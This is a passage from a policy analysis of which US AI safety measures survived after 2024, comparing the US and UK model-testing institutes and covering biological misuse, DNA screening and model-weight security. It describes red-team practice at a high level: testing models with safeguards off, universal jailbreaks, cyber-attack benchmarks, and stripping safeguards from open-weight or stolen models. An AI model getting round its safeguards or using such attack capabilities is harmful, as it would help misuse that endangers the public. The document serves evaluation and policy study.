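A stricter count, which excludes measures that survived only through a successor, drops the 2024 memorandum and the federal use rules from the survivors. That leaves two of six security measures (33 percent) and one of four others (25 percent). The result also depends on the classification of the testing centre. Its founders called it a safety institute, but by mid-2025 its official tasks covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. If it counts as a security measure, the first table changes to four of seven against one of three, which looks like modest evidence that the security label helped measures survive.

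Ten cases are too few to settle the matter anyway. Even if all six security measures had survived and two of the four others had failed, that would have been only moderately good evidence that the security argument helped. If two failures fell at random among the ten measures, both would be in the group of four with a probability of 6/45, or about 13 percent.

The ten cases are also not all independent. Trump ended the reporting duty, the civil rights tasks and the worker tasks with one signature, and the two surviving chip measures come from the same agency pursuing the same policy.

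Biden's order lasted less than a day under Trump, while the national security memorandum stayed in force for more than sixteen months. The national security label may have helped the memorandum last longer, but it was also far less well known than the order, and much of it directed the armed forces to use more AI, which the new administration wanted too.

### Why a defence statute didn't save the reporting duty

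A security label was not enough to protect a policy. The reporting duty was gone on the first day of the new presidency, even though it rested on a defence statute, dealt with weapons and hacking, and had been defended by BIS entirely in terms of defence.

The Trump administration seems to have objected to the reporting duty itself, although the duty might have lasted longer if Biden had issued it separately, as a short order about biological weapons. A national security label may protect a measure only if people can see it, and the duty was a few paragraphs inside an order that also dealt with equity and workers' rights. But the administration had months to rescue the duty. Trump's January order had set up a review of everything done under Biden's order, the draft rule was on BIS's agenda, and the Action Plan would have been an obvious place to revive it. Officials kept the evaluations but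 left out the reporting duty.

The cloud proposal was never adopted, even though it had a security rationale and rested on emergency powers. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that hackers could use. The customer checks originated in the *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, which Trump himself signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term.

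The national security argument also did not keep Biden's memorandum in place. Trump replaced it with another security document and gave a security reason, saying that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" that kept the best technology from American soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

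*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, complained that the new memorandum paid only lip service to constitutional rights.

Some of the safety content survived. The White House still wants military AI to be reliable, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also orders standard testing methods and offers to help companies protect their models. But its memorandum gives the civilian testing centre no role.

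### What predicts survival better

Low cost to companies does not explain which measures survived. The reporting duty was dropped even though it would have cost little, since a company with nothing new to declare could confirm that each quarter. The chip controls remain in place despite costing Nvidia a large part of its Chinese business.

Industry opposition is a somewhat better explanation of which measures survived. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the cloud identity checks costly and ineffective, and urged the government to revise or rescind the order behind them. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticised the use of computing thresholds in the reporting rule. Nvidia opposed the Diffusion Rule. None of these three measures survived. But Nvidia also opposed the China controls, and won only a partial loosening.

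The clearest pattern is that, of the five measures that put legal duties on companies, only the two aimed mainly at China survived (the chip controls and the checks on chip factories' customers). Of the other three, the reporting duty fell on American developers, the cloud proposal covered foreign customers of every nationality, and the Diffusion Rule capped sales to most of the world. Officials justified all five on security grounds, so that justification can't explain why only two survived. Two survivors picked at random from the five would be the two China measures one time in ten.

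Party politics largely explains which of the other five measures survived, all of which bound only government agencies or relied on cooperation. The two that failed concerned civil rights and workers, which were Democratic priorities, while the other three were useful to the new administration.

Later events fit this pattern, although such patterns are easy to find in hindsight and two explanations are a lot for ten cases. The June 2026 order that set up the voluntary preview of new models expressly ruled out a licensing requirement, according to Mondaq (2026). BIS's November rule on remote access addressed part of the concern behind the cloud proposal, but was aimed mainly at Chinese companies.

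### Ratings for the measures that survived

For this group, credit means how much the security argument raised a measure's chances of survival, whatever led to its adoption. Credit is low overall because rivalry with China would very probably have preserved the chip measures without any help from safety advocates, and any administration needs some rules for its own use of AI. It is medium for the testing centre. The new administration disliked the centre's original name and mission, and a security mission gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a reason to keep it.

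The measures in this group are moderately durable. All of them have outlasted a change of party, but officials loosened, renamed or rewrote most of them. Nearly all depend on executive decisions that another president could reverse.

The surviving measures have a low to medium effect on risk, mostly through the chip controls. They do little about misalignment in American models, because Trump revoked the requirement that would have made developers hand over their test results on deception and self-replication.

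## Government testing of frontier models

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models, and in 2025 both governments refocused theirs on security. Since then, the UK institute has kept its funding and continued to publish, while its US counterpart has lost two directors and largely stopped publishing. Because their security missions are similar, comparing them helps show how much of the US body's trouble comes from its mission and how much comes from conditions in Washington.

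### What companies agreed to

The UK institute started with far more money than the US centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes a much bigger American centre, puts the UK institute's initial funding at £100 million (about $125 million). The US centre was getting $10 million a year in mid-2025. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, it came out of Biden's executive order of October 2023. It is part of NIST, which writes technical standards and doesn't regulate companies.

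Neither institute can make a company hand over a model. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US centre test their models before release. That November the centre and the UK institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, and NIST lists their joint work among the centre's early achievements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department took down the web page about these new agreements the same month without explanation.

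### From agreement to report

A pre-release test usually goes like this:

1. A company signs a voluntary agreement with the institute.
2. Some time before launch, the company lets the testers use the model, often with its safeguards switched off. A model that refuses to write attack code looks harmless even if it could write the code very well, so testers need to see it without the refusals.
3. The institute brings in specialists. In the United States many come from the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), set up in November 2024. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* lists its members, who include the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings.
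4. Testers give the model tasks, over several attempts, and record how far it gets. Separately, they try to break the safeguards, for example with prompts that trick the model into answering forbidden questions.
5. They tell the company what they found. It can fix the weaknesses before launch, and may describe them in its system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model.
6. The institute may publish a report of its own.

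No one is required to act on the results, so a company can release a model whatever the testers find. The testers also need the company's goodwill to get access to its next model, which gives them a reason to be tactful.

Some tests also require the model weights, as the Federation of American Scientists' proposal points out. The government would then have to run the model on its own computers, which foreign intelligence services would have a strong motive to break into.

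### One evaluation in detail

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the two institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Customers could already use the model, so this wasn't a pre-release test in the usual sense, but the testers had run the same tasks on American models.

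One set of tasks was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Testers show the model a flaw and measure how far it gets toward a working attack. The early milestones are reaching the faulty code and making it crash. Later ones are reading and changing the program's memory at will, then taking control of the order in which it carries out instructions. The last is arbitrary code execution, which means running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine.

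The other test, The Last Ones, simulated a company network with about 20 machines. The model started with a foothold inside the network and had to complete 32 steps in sequence to finish the attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best earlier open-weight model) | Most cyber-capable US models |
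|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws taken as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the average step reached is a better guide to ability than the number of complete attacks. The institutes also warned that the simulated network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberate route through to the end.

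The institutes compare models that took different tests by placing them on a common scale, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. For example, 400 more points would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50 percent to about 91 percent. Kimi K3's score is uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench.

Repeating a test over time shows how fast models are improving. When the UK institute ran The Last Ones on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, the model averaged 22 steps and finished in three of ten attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes it as the first model to finish. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had averaged 16 steps. Kimi K3 was therefore roughly level with an American model five months older, at least on this test.

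Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks. Both governments knew this before Moonshot's planned release date for the weights, but neither had a way to stop the release.

### The US centre from 2025 to late 2026

Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported in May 2025 that the centre had narrowly avoided major cuts by DOGE, the second Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and that the government had left it out of the Paris summit. The name in that headline came from a draft press release, which gave the centre largely the same responsibilities as before.

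By 3 June the government had dropped "safety" from the institute's name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with a complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new remit was nevertheless mostly about security. The centre would look for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that leaves out misalignment, and check foreign models for backdoors. It would also defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

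Under this remit, CAISI evaluated Chinese models, including Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, which it judged the most capable Chinese model at the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to NIST, it also agreed to help test AI systems that federal agencies were considering buying.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run it. Burns started on a Monday and was out by Thursday. According to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), the Washington Post's sources said the White House forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was feuding with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a different account from a Commerce Department official, who said the department had decided to go in a different direction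 while Burns was still joining.

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, took over the centre and resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since also been its acting head.

A week after Trump signed the executive order of 2 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The centre could still test models and share results within the government.

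The pause wasn't complete, since NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later. The 21-page report on GLM-5.2, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), even compared the model's hacking skills with those of a named American model. But by November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

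The Associated Press found the centre in generally poor shape, with no permanent head and an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

That request is probably part of a larger change. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to co-manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

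In late November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the administration's AI czar, was due to take temporary charge of the White House cyber office as well (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). If Cairncross's share in managing the centre passed to Clayton with the job, an intelligence chief now helps run a unit of the Commerce Department.

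The centre also got another name in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This name change probably means very little. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains that Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The remit on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly word for word that of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

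### The UK institute over the same period

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few days after Vice President JD Vance dismissed AI safety in Paris and four months before the United States renamed its own institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or free speech. The timing suggests that the change was partly meant to please Washington, though this is weak evidence.

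The new name did the institute no visible harm. Transformer reported in July 2026 that it had almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff. This is consistent with the Associated Press's figure of eight times the funding, because Transformer adds a $10 million government loan, spread over two years, to the US centre's $10 million budget, bringing it to $15 million. The institute's funding comes to about $90 million by Transformer's ratio and $80 million by the Associated Press's.

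The UK institute, which still calls itself AISI, continues to publish under its own name about both American and Chinese models. It says its shorter hacking tasks have four difficulty levels, while its simulated networks test whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack alone. On the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

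The UK AI Security Institute has influence within government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its US counterpart reportedly tested Anthropic's newest models days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June 2026, but the publication Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision.

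### Did the security mission save the US centre?

Trump's officials had disowned AI safety and wanted to cut spending, yet they kept the centre, perhaps because Lutnick could defend its security remit. Safety advocates encouraged the new focus. When the new remit came out, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised its focus on security vulnerabilities and asked Congress to give the centre more money and authority.

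However, the centre escaped the DOGE cuts months before it received its new remit, so the remit can't have saved it then. It could already point to its security work in the TRAINS Taskforce. But the draft press release from May 2025 kept the word "safety" in the centre's name, so somebody in the administration evidently thought the centre could survive with it.

Lutnick's June announcement didn't emphasise security much either. Its title, in the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* listing, calls the renamed body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The centre had advantages besides security. Axios reported that both Republicans and Democrats thought it important. It cost little, and it gave the companies a single office in Washington to deal with, whose advice they could ignore. A body that would argue against foreign regulation was also useful to an administration that cared nothing for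 AI safety.

Much of the lobbying on record came later and was for enlarging the centre. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal, written by someone on an AI safety policy fellowship, called for $67 million to $155 million a year, mostly on grounds of national security. The proposed tests included deception and power-seeking by models, so this was the older safety agenda, now justified on security grounds. OpenAI called for a stronger centre in June 2026, a few days before the news of the publication halt.

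Republicans made the argument too. Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios that the centre's published research helps American companies compete and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Days earlier, the House Science Committee had advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). According to Transformer, the bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that committee rules allowed. An earlier draft of a broader bill would have provided $100 million.

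The security argument won the centre supporters who might otherwise have had no interest in it, and they may yet secure a legal basis for it. When the centre was at risk in early 2025, the argument was one of several reasons for leaving it alone.

### Did it bring secrecy and political control?

Securitisation theory predicts secrecy and a shift of power to the executive, and both have happened at the US centre. The publication halt came with an executive order that gave classified cyber testing to the Treasury and the security agencies. The Journal linked it to fears that models like Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. These fears were the original security argument, and officials who took them seriously might well want to keep test results secret.

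The reports the centre continued to publish in July don't fit that motive very well. If officials mainly feared that reports would help attackers, they should have worried about those on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Both are open-weight models, and NIST warned in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that users can get round the safeguards of such models. Yet the centre published both reports. A wish to control what the government says about American companies explains this better. There is also an innocent explanation, since the American models were more capable and results on an unreleased model are more sensitive.

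National security is an even weaker explanation for the missing findings on propaganda, since a China hawk would have wanted them included. Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's views and, where appropriate, publish the results. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cites reports that the centre's latest evaluations left this out.

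If the Post's sources are right, Burns was removed more because of a feud than because of secrets. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the problem is wider, and that the administration guts agencies and listens too readily to outside interests. On that view, the centre would have had trouble whatever its mission.

Britain is the best evidence that a security label doesn't have to stop a testing body from publishing. Its institute kept publishing after it added "Security" to its name in February 2025 and after it got an interim director from GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, in September 2025. One comparison between two countries can't settle much, and the UK institute is in an easier position because it reports mostly on companies based abroad. But the comparison suggests that the security mission alone doesn't explain what happened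 in Washington.

The centre's national security mission probably made political control easier. Once officials had described its work as a matter of weapons and hacking, the president's cyber director had an obvious claim to supervise it and a respectable reason to stop its reports. Advocates had themselves asked for some of this closeness to the White House. The Federation of American Scientists had proposed that the centre's director advise the president directly and contribute to the daily intelligence briefing. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could still bring the centre prominence and money. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry.

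### Ratings for the two institutes

| | US testing centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Medium, for its survival | Low |
| Durability | Medium | High |
| Effect on risk | Low | Low to medium |

At a rough guess, the US centre had an 85 percent chance of surviving 2025 with the security argument and a 60 percent chance without it. By the formula used earlier, the probability that it needed the argument to survive is about 29 percent. The argument deserves less credit for the centre's founding than for keeping it open.

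The UK institute owes more to safety advocates than to the security argument. Days before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak publicly warned that people might lose control of AI altogether, so the case for founding the institute went well beyond misuse. It also survived a change of government in July 2024, before it was renamed. The new name may have protected it from American disapproval, but there is little sign that any British minister wanted to close it.

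The US centre is still testing models, but it is less independent than it was and has very little to show the public. An act of Congress would make it more durable. The UK institute is working much as its founders intended.

The most useful evidence on whether testing has reduced risk is in the companies' own documents. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. Each vulnerability that a company fixes makes misuse a little harder. The US centre may have found some that remain undisclosed, but on the public record so far, the UK institute has done more to make American companies' models safe, even though it has no power over those companies.

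## Biological and chemical misuse

When the Commerce Department renamed the US testing centre in June 2025, it listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the dangers. By then Trump's officials had dropped or renamed much of what Biden's had called AI safety, and weapons misuse was more or less the core of the work that survived that year. In 2026 the government's work on frontier models turned to hacking, and its biological work continued mostly as rules for biologists and the companies that sell them DNA.

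### Why security agencies could take it on

Biological and chemical weapons were illegal long before language models existed. International conventions ban both, American law makes it a crime to build them, and laboratories must register with the government to hold the most dangerous pathogens.

The government also had laboratories and scientists who already held security clearances. Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories joined the testing centre's taskforce. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at one of them, Los Alamos. Employees who had never worked in a laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a small protein, some with help from an AI model and others with only the internet. The study had at most ten participants, too few for a conclusive result, but Los Alamos could run it with its own staff.

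The US government also already had guidance on preventing biological misuse. In its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), the Department of Health and Human Services proposed that companies check orders for synthetic DNA to stop "individuals with ill intent" from exploiting the business. It cited a 2004 presidential directive on biodefence as part of its authority. By contrast, misalignment had no criminal law, no national laboratory with decades of practice, and no agency that already saw it as its job.

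### Does AI help a novice make a weapon?

Researchers call the extra ability a model gives its user "uplift". They usually measure it by giving one group a model and another group only the internet, then comparing results.

Early trials found little evidence that language models helped with biological misuse. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) summarises one by RAND, which randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without the models available in summer 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, with 50 biologists and 50 students, also found no significant effect.

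RAND and OpenAI published these results in January 2024, three months after Biden's order had assigned agencies their biological tasks. Officials in 2023 were therefore acting on expert warnings such as Amodei's, not on controlled trials. The two null results didn't change their minds, which is more reasonable than it sounds, because both trials were small and the models were improving quickly.

In 2025 the evidence on knowledge became much stronger. The Virology Capabilities Test, by Götting and colleagues, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored 5 percent on the same test with the internet alone and 28 percent with language models. Across all the study's tests,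 models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On one long written task, however, the internet-only group scored slightly higher.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute gives a similar result. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. The difference in success rates is a smaller multiple. If a hypothetical 20 percent of the internet-only group had succeeded, the rate among model users would have been about 54 percent.

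These were all tests on paper or on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial in a working laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on practice tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block answers about dangerous biology.

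Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without access (6.6 percent). The median forecaster in a Forecasting Research Institute survey had expected 27 percent of those with access and 12 percent of those without to complete them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. Its results are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. People with models tended to get further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

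A reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio casts doubt on the view that the trial shows laboratory work depends on manual skill a chatbot can't teach. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task. The original coding implied that 56 people in the model group had planned the task correctly. Only 12 finished it, which seemed to show how hard the manual part was. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 41 percent of those succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and the 2026 models they tested no longer made several of the same mistakes.

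The trial is therefore weaker evidence about the models of late 2026 than its headline result suggests. The people with bad plans might have failed in the lab anyway, and only a repeat with current models would show how much has changed. AI clearly helps novices with the intellectual part of the work and may now help with the hands-on part too.

The trials described here all concern biology. For chemistry, the UK institute has published results from a set of more than 280 questions, on which models caught up with experts later than they did in biology. Answers to questions are much weaker evidence of whether anyone could make a weapon than trials are.

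### The companies' safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier model, and in July OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent. Each company acted because it could no longer rule out that its model would significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, though neither had shown that its model could guide a novice through the whole process. This standard requires less evidence, which is sensible when the possible harm is so large.

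The main addition was a second layer of software that watches conversations and blocks dangerous ones, in case the model fails to refuse. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) describes related steps at Google DeepMind, which set formal thresholds for high-risk capabilities, and at Meta, which claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98 percent of bioweapons requests.

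The UK institute tests how well a model's safeguards withstand a determined attacker, which a refusal rate doesn't show. It tries to find a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards that works across many forbidden requests. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours to get them from another released six months later. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but it says companies defend against biological misuse better than against most other kinds.

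These safeguards work poorly for open-weight models because users can remove them. Open-weight models also affect how companies judge their own models. In November 2026, the developer of the model Beam ran a small trial to see whether Beam gave a novice more help than the open-weight Kimi K3 in planning how to reconstruct a virus. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the result as one input in assessing the marginal risk of release, but reports that it was not statistically significant. Marginal risk is reasonable to measure, but each capable open model raises the baseline, so a later model can look acceptable under this test and still be dangerous. No federal rule specifies which comparison a company should use.

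### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A model can explain how to make a virus but can't supply the materials. Someone building a virus from scratch will probably need synthetic DNA, and the companies that sell it can screen both the order and the customer. This screening became the most concrete biological policy of the period, and it began well before the security argument about AI.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces US screening policy from voluntary government guidance in 2010, through industry standards updated in 2017, to revised guidance in 2023. In October 2023, Biden's AI order directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to make screening a condition of federal research funding. The stated aim of OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) was to manage "the risks of AI" while keeping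 its benefits for biology. Parts of the framework took effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

Nine days later Trump signed an order on biological research that required agencies to revise or replace the framework. The order is best known for requiring an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful. Republicans prioritized this because of the dispute over whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. The replacement framework came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

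NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new rules. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that print them, from approved suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through screening software that NIST has verified;
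- check who the customer is;
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The Trump administration's rules on nucleic acid synthesis screening are stricter than the 2024 framework they replaced. A researcher who breaks them can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance.

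The US rules on synthetic DNA have two large weaknesses. They exempt privately funded buyers, and they leave NIST with a great deal to do without assured funding. Drew Endy of Stanford raised the second point in comments to *Science*, reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of MIT told *Science* that the rules would make misuse harder but that some of their key wording was vague.

Biosecurity screening software seems fairly good. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four programs on dangerous proteins that AI had reformulated and found that two detected them robustly. Upgrades improved the other two.

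Safety advocates were visibly active in the second round of policy. In July 2025 Scott Weathers of Americans for Responsible Innovation sent the White House advice framed in the administration's own terms. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025) praised Trump's "bold" order for putting America first by keeping genetic material from bad actors. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists Nobel laureates, security experts from both parties and DNA manufacturers among the other signatories.

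Trump had ordered the November policy a year earlier, so the letter can't have caused it, though it may have helped get the overdue policy finished. The letter had asked for a law covering every buyer. Two bipartisan bills, one from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would do roughly that, but neither had passed when the policy came out.

Screening also had other sources of support. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes its momentum to a rare agreement between the parties on national security, support from industry, and several biosecurity incidents. Industry has a clear motive, since companies that already pay for screening would like their competitors to pay too.

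### What is binding in December 2026

Nextgov reported the funding ban listed in the table's third row. Its article *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that the policy does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves certain foreign entities, and that it creates a group of officials to monitor how AI and biology develop together.

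| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Criminal bans on biological and chemical weapons | Binding on everyone, and older than the AI debate |
| DNA screening, federally funded buyers | Binding as a funding condition, phased in until October 2027 |
| No federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research | Binding on recipients since July 2026 |
| DNA screening, private US buyers | Voluntary |
| British guidance on DNA screening | Voluntary |
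| US and UK government tests of AI models | Voluntary |
| AI companies' biological safeguards | Voluntary under federal law |

The binding federal rules all apply to people who handle biological or chemical materials, and none requires an AI company to test a model or block a dangerous answer.

### Hacking took over in 2026

Weapons misuse does not seem to be the core of the safety policy that survived. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the main federal order on frontier models, sets benchmarks only for cyber capability. The institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 that July likewise covered hacking, although open-weight models with weak safeguards are exactly what biosecurity experts worry about.

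The most likely reason the order's benchmarks left biology out is that officials could see that models were able to hack. They were completing simulated attacks and finding real flaws in software, while the best laboratory trial in biology had found no significant uplift. Biological results are harder to publish safely, so there may be secret work on biology, but that would hardly explain the omission.

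Britain gave biological and chemical misuse higher priority. Its institute tests models for both, works with companies on their safeguards, and publishes general results while withholding the dangerous details. It also tests models for hacking and loss of control.

### Ratings for biological and chemical misuse

The security argument deserves medium credit for DNA screening. Screening had been proposed more than a decade before 2023, but it stayed voluntary until an order about AI made it a condition of funding. Trump's later order therefore had a requirement to replace. As a rough guess, a binding federal screening policy had a 70 percent chance of existing by December 2026 with the argument about AI and a 40 percent chance without it, since the politics of Covid might have produced one anyway. If such a policy exists by then, the probability that it needed the argument is about 43 percent.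 The argument's credit for the companies' safeguards is low, because Anthropic and OpenAI had their own reasons to fear a disaster involving their models.

The durability of these gains is medium. The screening requirements were uncertain for 18 months and were then strengthened, but they rest on executive policy and most are still being phased in. The companies can weaken their own safeguards at any time.

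The effect on risk is low to medium for biological misuse. Seven hours of expert work and a supplier who asks questions are both real obstacles for an amateur, but open-weight models avoid the need for that work, and private buyers can still look for a supplier that doesn't ask. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) hope to have more than 80 percent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030, so even people working on the problem expect gaps for years. The effect is low for chemical weapons because the AI debate produced no comparable new rule. None of these measures addresses misalignment.

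## Protecting model weights from theft

The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI built against biological misuse work only while the companies run the models themselves. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the monitoring software and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The thief also avoids nearly all the cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that encourages companies to release models carefully.

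The other safety reason for guarding weights is to preserve time for testing. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a rival who stole a leading model could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" and make the race worse. A company that has just lost its best model to a competitor will find it harder to justify two extra months of testing for the next one. This is Amodei's "breathing room" argument applied to companies, and it has the same weakness.

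A stolen model also goes out of date, and the thief still needs chips to run it at scale and skilled people to build its successor. The thief would depend less on skilled people if the model could do the research itself, which Anthropic considers plausible as soon as early 2027.

### RAND's five security levels

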